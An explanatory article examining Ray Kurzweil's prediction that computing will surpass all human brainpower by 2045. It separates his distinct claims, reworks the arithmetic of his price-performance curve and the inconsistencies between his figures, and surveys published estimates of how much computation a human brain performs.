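# Will a machine exceed the combined brainpower of all humans by 2045? The forecast, its arithmetic and its critics

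## What exactly is supposed to happen by 2045?

The forecast that a machine will exceed the combined brainpower of all humans by 2045 goes back to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later became a researcher at Google. Magazines and websites have repeated it since the 2000s. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil projected the long fall in the price of computing decades into the future and set 2045 as the date of the "Singularity", his term for a profound transformation of human life by machine intelligence. His 2024 sequel keeps the date but describes the event differently.

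The popular sentence runs together four of his statements, and each of them concerns a different quantity:

1. The thousand-dollar claim: by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy as much computing speed as all human brains have together.
2. The parity claim: in the early 2030s, one year's new computers, taken together, will match all human brains.
3. The billionfold claim: in 2045, one year's new computers will have a billion times the power of all human intelligence.
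4. The merger claim: by 2045, people will connect their brains to AI and expand their own intelligence a millionfold.

Only the thousand-dollar claim is about a single machine. The parity and billionfold claims are about all the computing hardware the world's factories produce in a year, and the merger claim is about people. We need a few units to see how much these claims differ.

### Speeds, prices and growth

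A computer runs a program in small steps, such as adding two numbers, and the number of steps it completes per second is a rough measure of its speed. Older comparisons use instructions per second. Engineers usually rate AI hardware in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Kurzweil uses "calculations per second", or cps, which he defines only loosely so that he can apply the same unit to a mechanical calculator, a modern chip and a brain.

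Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ cps (a one followed by sixteen zeros, or ten quadrillion), though other researchers' estimates are much higher or lower. He rounds the human population to ten billion, or 10¹⁰. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he multiplies the two numbers, which means adding their exponents, and gets 10²⁶ cps for the whole human race. The first three claims use this total as their yardstick.

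*Computer performance by orders of magnitude* lists the American machine El Capitan as the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, at 1.72×10¹⁸ operations per second. If one of its operations counts as one of Kurzweil's calculations, El Capitan has the computing power of about 172 brains. Matching 10²⁶ calculations per second would take about 58 million El Capitans.

Kurzweil expects exponential growth to close gaps of this size. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If its doubling time is D years, after t years it is 2^(t/D) times its starting value. In his questions and answers on the 2005 book, Kurzweil gives the doubling time of information technology as about one year, which yields a factor of about a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. To show how poorly intuition copes with this,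 he compares counting thirty steps by ones, which gets to thirty, with thirty doublings, which multiply the starting figure by more than a billion, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*.

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the forty years from 2005 to 2045, a quantity that doubles every year grows about a trillionfold. If it doubles every two years, it grows only about a millionfold, which is a million times less. Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that the doubling time has shrunk, from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle of it and one year by 2005.

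The doubling that Kurzweil tracks is in price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys after adjustment for inflation. His 2005 book plots it as calculations per second per $1,000, in a chart titled *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*. Moore's law is the narrower observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Price-performance can improve after transistors stop shrinking, if somebody finds a better design or a cheaper way to manufacture, and it can stall while they are still shrinking, if new factories cost too much. It can also be measured for computers built before the transistor. The sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, treats Moore's law as one instance of a broader trend and reports that, after adjustment for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much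 computing at the time of writing as it did in 2005.

### What each claim compares with humanity

In these units, the claim is that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. Kurzweil predicts this by the mid-2040s in his main text, but around 2049 in the appendix, where he uses a formula fitted to twentieth-century machines. Four years is a small difference in a forecast that looks forty years ahead, but it means that 2045 is a rounded judgement rather than the output of a single equation.

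The parity claim depends on how much the world spends on computation. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, lays out the reasoning. Kurzweil assumed that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030, and that this would buy 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps of new capacity each year in the early 2030s. The low end of that range is his estimate for all living humans combined. He declined to call this point the Singularity, because he thought it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence.

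The billionfold claim follows almost directly from the thousand-dollar claim. When $1,000 buys one humanity's worth of computing, a yearly budget of $1 trillion, which is a billion times larger, buys a billion humanities' worth. If price-performance falls short, the thousand-dollar claim fails, and so does the billionfold claim unless spending rises enough to compensate.

The date when a machine matches all humans therefore also depends on the machine's price. On Kurzweil's figures, such a machine would cost a trillion dollars in the early 2030s and a thousand dollars in the mid-2040s. A government that could afford a whole year's output of computers could have one about a decade before 2045. The popular version of the claim leaves out the price, which is the only thing that ties the claim to 2045.

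Yearly production is also easy to confuse with installed stock. Yearly production is the computing capacity that manufacturers add in one year. Installed stock is all the capacity in working order at a given time, including machines from earlier years. Comparing "all computers" with "all brains" requires the stock, because "all brains" means those of everyone alive. AI Impacts pointed out that Kurzweil calculates production although his conclusion requires stock, and judged the difference minor as long as hardware lasts only a few years.

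Suppose computers last five years and each year's production is double the previous year's. The stock is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1⁄16, or about 1.9 times the latest year's production, and it passes any given threshold roughly a year before production does. If production doubles only every three years, the stock is about 3.3 times the latest year's production. This difference between stock and production is negligible next to a factor of a billion, but it can move the date when machines first draw level with humans by several years.

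Kurzweil predicts that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. But the arithmetic behind this prediction only counts calculations, and he treats 10²⁶ cps as equivalent to everything that human minds can do. Elsewhere in the book, he grants that machines will need the right software as well as the hardware.

### What "singularity" means

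Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a function has no defined value, such as where it would require dividing by zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. Its technological sense grew out of an idea from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word to Good's scenario in the 1980s, as Lev Grossman recounted in his TIME cover story (2011).

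Kurzweil has defined the Singularity in somewhat different ways. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he described a future period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human existence. In his questions and answers on the 2005 book, he was closer to Good, calling the arrival of machines with the range and subtlety of human intelligence "just the precursor". The Singularity comes later, once machines have redesigned themselves through faster and faster cycles and unenhanced people can no longer follow the technical progress. His forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is therefore separate from his forecast for 2045. The test compares one machine with one person, as a judge tries to tell them apart by conversation.

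In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calls the term "singularity" a metaphor for the inability of present-day minds to comprehend so radical a shift. He does not mean that anything becomes infinite. Exponential growth, however steep, is finite at every date, but some other growth equations reach infinity at a finite date, such as one in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Kurzweil works through equations of this kind in the appendix to his 2005 book and sets them aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

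None of these definitions includes a number to check at the start of 2046. The billionfold figure is such a number, and Kurzweil gives it as his reason for choosing 2045.

### From the book to the magazine cover

The forecast had been in print for more than five years when Grossman's article appeared. Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* dates the issue February 21, 2011, and gives the title as "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* reports that the same headline ran on the cover of every edition, in the United States, Europe, Asia and the South Pacific, and calls this the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far in the popular media. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) also treats the cover as the moment when a fringe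 topic reached the mainstream.

Grossman explained the price-performance curve for general readers and then reported the billionfold claim quite accurately. He wrote that in 2045 the quantity of artificial intelligence "created" would be about a billion times the sum of all existing human intelligence. The word "created" means that the figure refers to one year's production.

Retellings dropped the reference to yearly production. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, written after a conference of Kurzweil's followers in October 2011, gives 2045 as the date when computer intelligence will exceed that of all humanity by one billion times. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* also drops the billion, and has computers significantly exceeding "the sum total of human brainpower". That is nearly the popular claim, except that the popular claim is about a single machine.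 The single machine comes from another part of the forecast. In *What is the Pace of Technological Change?*, a talk on whether progress is really exponential, Carroll said that Kurzweil expects thousand-dollar computers in 2045 to be about as powerful as all the human brains on the planet. Combining the two versions and leaving out the price gives the claim that one machine will outthink humanity.

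### The 2024 wording

Kurzweil now emphasizes people merging with machines. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicts that nanotechnology will extend human brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, so that people "merge with AI" and gain millions of times the computational power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes. The book's jacket gives the gain as a millionfold by 2045. In an interview excerpted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he said that robots the size of molecules would make this possible by entering the brain through its capillaries.

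Kurzweil's idea of a merger dates back at least to the 2005 book. Its first chapter, in the copy at The Kurzweil Library, refers to the nonbiological portion of "our" intelligence, as though the machines were part of us. A few weeks after the magazine cover, IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011) summarized him as expecting a billionfold expansion in the intelligence of "our human machine civilization", which has elements of both the billionfold claim and the merger claim. *How near is the Singularity?* preserves television remarks in which Richard Stengel, then the magazine's managing editor, presented the cover story as "a kind of cyborgian era". By 2024, TIME's profile *Ray Kurzweil* defined the singularity as the moment when humans merge with AI and traced the 2045 prediction to the 2011 cover.

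The millionfold figure is measured against one person's brain and the billionfold figure against all human brains combined, so the smaller number is not a retreat from the larger. Under the billionfold claim, one year's new machines would supply 10³⁵ cps. Shared equally among ten billion people, that comes to 10²⁵ cps each, the equivalent of a billion brains per person. The merger claim requires a thousandth of that computing power, but it demands far more of biology and medicine, because cheap computing does not by itself get a molecular robot into anyone's brain.

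The claims need different evidence. The thousand-dollar claim depends on how much computing a brain does, whether prices have followed Kurzweil's curve since 2005, and whether any law will keep them falling for another two decades. Testing the parity claim requires counting the world's machines, both those made each year and those already in use. The billionfold claim requires the same price curve and growth in capacity. It also requires that a machine with a brain's computing power have a brain's abilities, which is the premise behind attempts to predict when human-level AI will arrive by comparing machines with the brain. The merger claim has no comparable curve to extend, so the closest thing to a test is Kurzweil's record on earlier dated predictions, including those about devices in the body.

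## How did Kurzweil calculate the date?

The year 2045 comes from a short passage in Kurzweil's 2005 book, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". It is based on a curve of computing prices that he had been extending in print since at least 1999. Between 2001 and 2008, his predicted year for $1,000 of computing to match all human brains varied by about a decade, although he barely changed his inputs.

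Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, has chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, but none for 2045. He predicted that it would take a supercomputer to match one human brain in 2009, that the same power would cost $4,000 in 2019, and that $1,000 would buy the power of a thousand brains in 2029. The computing power a dollar buys would have to grow 4,000-fold between 2019 and 2029, which takes twelve doublings, or one every ten months.

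Ten billion brains is ten million times as many as a thousand, so reaching that number takes another 23 doublings. That would take until 2048 at ten months per doubling, or until 2052 at a year per doubling. The 1999 figures therefore already give a date near the middle of the century, but a few years later than 2045.

### The fitted curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, put an equation to the curve. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 bought, and he gave this formula as a match for the data:

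cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In the formula, (year − 1900)/100 is the number of centuries since 1900, and 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. The formula starts with 6, multiplies it by 3.4 for every century since 1900, subtracts 11, and raises 10 to the result. For 1900, the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, which gives a speed of 10⁻⁵ cps, or about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion cps.

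An ordinary exponential makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil's curve bends upward even there, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. He calls this a double exponential and has a theory of why technology should follow one, but the three constants do something humbler. They fix where the curve stood in 1900, where it stood in 2000, and how sharply it bends. Working the formula through for a few years gives these values, with one brain at 10¹⁶ cps:

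| Year | Power of ten | What $1,000 buys | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | one calculation every 28 hours | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 0.1 | about one calculation per second | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | a four-millionth of a brain | 14 months |
| 2023 | 16.0 | one brain | 11 months |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 11 brains | 10½ months |
| 2032 | 19.2 | 1,500 brains | 10 months |
| 2045 | 24.4 | 240 million brains | 8 months |
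| 2049 | 26.2 | 14 billion brains | 8 months |

In 2001 Kurzweil took four dates from this analysis. A thousand dollars would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and that of the human race around 2049. One cent would buy the same capacities around 2037 and 2059. He repeated the first three dates in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, although he had halved his estimate of one brain's capacity from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ cps. The rounded dates didn't change because the lower estimate requires only one fewer doubling, which takes less than a year on this curve by the 2020s.

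In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil claimed that a brain estimate wrong by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a small number of years. His formula supports this. The 2005 book gives 10¹⁴ cps as its lowest estimate for one brain and 10¹⁹ as an upper bound. With ten billion people, the human-race date is 2044 using the lowest figure and 2055 using the highest, so a hundred-thousandfold difference in the brain estimate moves the date by eleven years.

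The date depends far more on whether growth keeps accelerating than on the estimate of the brain's capacity. A plain exponential through the formula's values for 1900 and 2000 has a constant doubling time of 2.1 years, and on that curve $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps in 2115. If growth instead holds steady at the faster pace that the formula gives for 2000, the date is 2066. The date is 2049 only if the doubling time keeps shrinking for another half-century, from 14 months to 8. The brain estimate has little effect on the formula's date because of the same shrinkage. If prices halve only every two years, a hundred-thousandfold error in the estimate shifts the date by 33 years.

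In a note to the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also assumed that the calculations in his data for 2000 and later were the kind that simulated networks of neurons perform. He expected these to cost at most a hundredth as much as calculations on an ordinary processor, particularly on chips that work partly with continuous electrical signals instead of ones and zeros. He estimated that computing then took about six years to become 100 times cheaper, and would take less time later. If the fitted curve includes this discount, ordinary calculations reach 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 in about 2053 instead of 2049.

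The formula also cannot hold for the whole century. In the 2005 book Kurzweil puts the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer at around 10⁵⁰ cps, and the formula passes that speed per $1,000 around 2090. By 2100 it gives 10⁵⁸ cps. The curve has to flatten before then unless $1,000 buys a great many kilograms of computer running at the physical limit. This contradicts the 2001 essay, where he wrote that on his models computing would not approach such limits before 2100. The problem does not directly undermine a forecast for 2045, when the formula is still 25 powers of ten below the limit. But it does mean that the formula describes past machines, that extending it to future ones needs a justification, and that after some date no justification will be possible.

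### Setting the date

The passage in the 2005 book doesn't use the formula. Kurzweil works with round numbers:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps, or ten brains' worth.
2. The world spends more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, and this will rise to $1 trillion by 2030.
3. A trillion dollars is 10⁹ purchases of $1,000 each. So the world will build 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps of new capacity a year, equal to all human brains.
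4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps.
5. The same trillion dollars will then buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The last figure is the billionfold claim, on which he bases the date of 2045.

Kurzweil assumes that spending rises tenfold between 2005 and 2030, a modest rate of about 10 percent a year, which he calls conservative. After 2030 he keeps the budget at about a trillion dollars, so the whole billionfold increase between the third step and the fifth has to come from cheaper computing.

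Kurzweil gives a second figure for the early 2030s, which includes special-purpose chips and computing power borrowed over the internet. He thinks $1,000 will probably buy about 10²⁰ cps with these, bringing a year's production to 10²⁹ cps. That is the top of the range he gives for parity with all human brains, although it is a thousand times their combined capacity.

Kurzweil explains both shortcuts earlier in the chapter, where he estimates when $1,000 will buy a single brain's worth of computing. His chart gives 2025. A special-purpose chip has circuits designed for one repetitive task, such as drawing the moving images in a video game. Kurzweil credits such chips with a thousandfold gain in price-performance, which he reckons takes about eight years off the date. The other shortcut is to borrow unused computing power. He estimates that at least 99 percent of the capacity of the internet's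 computers is unused, so using it could add another factor of 100 or 1,000. Allowing for the shortcuts, he settles on about 2020.

If my $1,000 computer borrows your idle machine, I have more computing power but the world has the same amount as before. Multiplying the boosted figure by a billion purchases therefore counts the borrowed machines repeatedly. The chips don't create this double counting, and they can support the figure of 10²⁹ by themselves if they deliver a thousandfold gain on everything a simulated brain has to do. Kurzweil thinks they will because the brain is repetitive too. The cerebellum, which holds more than half of its neurons, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

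### Where the figures disagree

The chapter and the appendix formula disagree at both the start and the end of Kurzweil's calculation. For 2032 the formula gives 1.5 × 10¹⁹ cps per $1,000, which is 150 times the chapter's figure of 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, a fortieth of what the chapter needs. Rounding might explain the 2045 gap on its own, since the formula makes up a factor of 40 in less than four years, but it doesn't readily explain two errors in opposite directions.

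This makes the climb between them extraordinarily steep. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2032 and "the mid-2040s" means 2045, they have to fit into 13 years, or one about every five months. Nothing else Kurzweil published on the subject in these years requires such a pace. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), for instance, he dated the thousand-dollar match for one brain to around 2020 and for all brains to 2055, adding that he might be off by a year or two. Each pair of dates implies a doubling time:

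| Where Kurzweil gives the figures | What $1,000 buys at first | What it buys later | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | a quarter of a brain, 2019 | 1,000 brains, 2029 | 10 months |
| 2001 essay and 2005 appendix | one brain, 2023 | all brains, 2049 | 9 months |
| 2005 chapter, on the brain's capacity | 1,000 brains, 2030 | all brains, 2050 | 10 months |
| 2005 chapter, on the date | ten brains, early 2030s | all brains, mid-2040s | 5 months |
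| 2008 article | one brain, 2020 | all brains, 2055 | 13 months |

The third row comes from the same chapter as the fourth. Some pages before he sets the date, Kurzweil writes that by 2030 it will take a "village" of about a thousand brains to match $1,000 of computing, and that by 2050 the same sum will exceed all human brains on Earth. A thousand brains is 10¹⁹ cps, a hundred times the figure he later uses for the early 2030s to set the date.

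On a charitable reading, the 10²⁶ cps of the mid-2040s may already include the special chips, in which case the right starting point is 10²⁰ and not 10¹⁷. The climb then takes 20 doublings at about eight months each, which is close to the formula's pace for those years. But if special chips count, the computing capacity the world produces each year in the early 2030s is already a thousand times that of all human brains, which makes it much harder for Kurzweil to dismiss that period as mere parity.

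The two parts of the book also differ on spending. In the chapter, the world spends more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, while in the appendix the resources available for computation are "already about one trillion dollars per year". Combining the trillion with the formula puts parity, when one year's production equals all human brains, at around 2026. Using the chapter's slower rise in spending delays parity by only a few months. The calculation therefore puts parity several years earlier than the chapter does, although it puts the thousand-dollar machine later, in 2049.

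The year 2045 is still a reasonable reading of Kurzweil's curve, since most of his figures imply that $1,000 will buy computing power equal to that of all human brains between the mid-2040s and the mid-2050s. But his predictions differ, so we can't check the forecast against a given year's prices without saying which one we mean. For example, a $1,000 machine with 10¹⁷ cps in 2026 would match the formula exactly but be about six years ahead of the chapter's prediction.

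### Why a billion?

Even with consistent prices, the date would depend on Kurzweil's threshold, the point when one year's hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. AI Impacts, which reconstructed the calculation in eight steps, found no explanation for this threshold. If the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen at that point. AI Impacts suggests that the threshold might instead give an upper bound, a date by which something disruptive should surely have happened, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2045.

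The billion is just the world's computing budget divided by the price of a personal computer. Had Kurzweil asked when a million-dollar machine would match humanity, the same reasoning would have produced a threshold of a million and an earlier date. With the appendix formula and a constant budget of $1 trillion a year, the possible thresholds fall as follows:

| One year's production, as a multiple of all human brains | cps per $1,000 required | Year |
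|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁰ | 2034 |
| 1 million | 10²³ | 2042 |
| 1 billion | 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| 1 trillion | 10²⁹ | 2055 |

AI Impacts also finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive when those of the mid-2040s would. Kurzweil's choice is partly defensible. At parity, a year's machines add as much computing power as humanity already has, and it would be strange to call that doubling a rupture in history. But this defence covers only the first row of the table. It doesn't explain why he waits until a year's machines have a billion times humanity's computing power, when they reach a thousand times that power just eight years after parity.

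His own view of machines makes waiting harder to justify. In the same passage he argues that machines with merely equal capacity will be more powerful than our brains, because they combine human pattern recognition with accurate memory and can share skills with one another. He adds that they will always run at peak capacity, whereas humanity makes poor use of its 10²⁶ cps. If so, a machine that only matches humanity's calculations per second is already superior in effect. AI Impacts has a different objection, that having some of these advantages does not show that a machine is better overall. A pocket calculator adds numbers faster and more accurately than any accountant, but that does not mean it could run the firm.

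The peak-capacity argument is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's estimate that at least 99 percent of the internet's computing capacity lies unused. He treats the unused capacity as a resource to tap, but it performs no computation until someone does. This matters for AI Impacts' objection about production and stock. With a doubling every five months, the stock is only about a quarter larger than the latest year's production, and using the stock in the calculation would bring the date forward by less than two months. But AI Impacts also mentions the computation that machines actually perform in a year, which could be much smaller. If 99 percent of the capacity stayed idle, the formula's date for the billionfold threshold would slip from 2049 to 2053.

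AI Impacts' last objection concerns software, which the calculation leaves out. Kurzweil expects the software for one brain to arrive about a decade after the hardware, so around 2030, some fifteen years before 2045. He supports this forecast by citing growth in neuroscience, where the resolution of brain scanners and the size of databases both double about once a year, and researchers quickly turn new data into working models. AI Impacts replies that this shows software developing "fast" in some sense, but that Kurzweil neither measures the progress in years nor compares it with progress in hardware. He can count the doublings left before hardware reaches his target of 10¹⁶ cps, but he has no such target for understanding the brain, so a yearly doubling in scanning resolution or data cannot be used to date the software.

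## How much computing does a human brain do?

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ cps for one human brain is one of many published estimates, which run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³. A brain doesn't execute a list of instructions, so researchers can't look up its speed as they would a chip's. They instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Their estimates depend on how they convert activity in nerve tissue into arithmetic, and even more on what they think the computer must reproduce.

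Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and compared four ways to estimate the brain's computing power. Some researchers start with the computing needed to imitate a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, then scale it up to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between brain cells, work out how much computing the brain's energy supply allows, or measure how much its parts communicate. Researchers also use different units (instructions, calculations, floating-point operations), but these differences are small compared with the disagreement about the brain.

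### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
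2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

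The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is shaky. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by the number of neurons and got only 10¹³. Carlsmith reports that Moravec later preferred to scale by size because he thought the retina's neurons were unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has made his own brain estimates, objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and favoured counting neurons. The retina's weight is also uncertain. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar at 0.4, which by itself changes the answer twentyfold. Carlsmith scaled Moravec's billion operations by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got estimates from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

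Moravec found some support for his estimate in chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if it was one three-hundredth, the same match would support a brain estimate ten times higher.

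He used the estimate to predict two dates. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of 100 of his target, so he expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough. But he doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available more cheaply. He cared more about when a robot's "brain" would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s if progress continued at the rate of the late 1990s.

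His earlier estimate also came with a forecast that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith gives the V100, a chip that sold for roughly $10,000 in 2020, as an example of hardware that runs at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If one floating-point operation counts as one instruction, the older forecast came true early in its window, at ten times the predicted speed. Hardware had also reached the speed in the 1998 target, but at ten times the intended price.

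More recent estimates of the computing needed to imitate the retina are higher than Moravec's. He allowed for detecting edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Two research groups trained neural networks (programs built from layers of simple, adjustable units) to predict the signals that retinal cells send. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used salamander retinas and natural images. Their predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with a benchmark of 0.8 set by the retina's own reliability. Batty and colleagues (2017) captured about 80 percent of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per nerve fibre, compared with Moravec's thousand. Scaling these figures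 up to a whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

He treats this as weak evidence for a high figure, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be as large as their designers made them. The salamander network spends about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on images of 50 by 50 pixels. A good image classifier uses about half as much computing to sort photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into a thousand categories at ten per second. But the retina learns less than most of the brain and its signals flow mostly in one direction, so typical brain tissue may do more computing than the retina.

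Scaling up from the classifier itself would mean dividing its computing by the fraction it performs of the work of the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes sight. Nobody knows that fraction. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded from 307 neurons in the first visual area of monkeys. The image on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In mice, the same area also responds to the animal's own movements.

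### Where Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ comes from

Kurzweil scaled up from other regions of the brain. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had built working models of the regions that locate sounds, and from these Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. At the University of Texas, a simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum took 10⁸ cps, or 10⁴ per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ cps. To be cautious, he used 10¹⁶ cps, ten times the higher result.

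The cerebellum is an unusual region to generalize from. According to Carlsmith, it contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its mass, and uses less than a tenth of its energy. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which have comparatively few connections. If a neuron in the cerebral cortex does more computing than a granule cell, 10⁴ cps per neuron is too low, and Kurzweil's extra factor of ten may help correct the underestimate rather than just round the figure up.

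He gives a much higher figure, 10¹⁹ cps, for simulating every connection in enough detail to reproduce a particular person's personality:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹ cps

The figure of a hundred transactions per second is the weak point. Kurzweil derived it from the time a connection takes to reset, about five milliseconds, so it is close to a top speed. The average is much lower because firing uses energy. Peter Lennie (2003) calculated that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times per second on average, and that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 times per second. With that rate and the rest of Kurzweil's numbers unchanged, simulating every connection takes 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ cps, which is within a factor of ten of his estimate from scaling up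 brain regions.

### What is one signal worth?

Counting signals is the most common way to estimate the brain's computing power, and the one Carlsmith relies on most. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching fibres called dendrites. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike along a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other cells. The strength of a synapse, also called its weight, determines how much the spike changes the next neuron's voltage.

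A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. The estimate of the brain's computing then depends on how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of each arriving spike.

The lowest estimate is one operation per spike, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. But a real spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and its timing relative to other spikes can decide whether the cell fires. Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for this rise and fall. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure to leave room for other details, which gives him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

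Synapses also change strength as the brain learns, and a model that could not learn would fail at many things people do. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, so the amount of computing this requires is very uncertain. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to between 1 and 100 operations per spike. The usual training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computing needed to run them, since each forward pass through the network needs a backward pass of about the same size. The brain's energy use also suggests that learning may not need far more computing than signalling does. On Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. This is suggestive at best, since a process that uses little energy in a cell can take an enormous number of operations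 to simulate.

The brain has about as many glia as neurons. Glia support the neurons, but they also send signals and may take part in processing information. By one estimate, though, a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Neurons also release larger molecules that drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, but releasing one packet of them can take several hundred spikes. Carlsmith's best guess is that none of this adds much to the total.

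Carlsmith's range depends on his choice to count operations only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, even if nothing has happened there. With one-millisecond steps and one operation per update, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. If something important happens in synapses between spikes, his range is too low by several powers of ten.

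### Do dendrites compute?

A simple model adds up a neuron's inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Real dendrites can do more than deliver inputs to be added. Signals arriving on the same branch can strengthen or weaken one another, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. A neuron might therefore work less like one unit of an artificial network and more like a small network. Carlsmith's figures for different models, rounded here, show how much is at stake:

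| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the membrane | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer artificial network trained to imitate a detailed neuron | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
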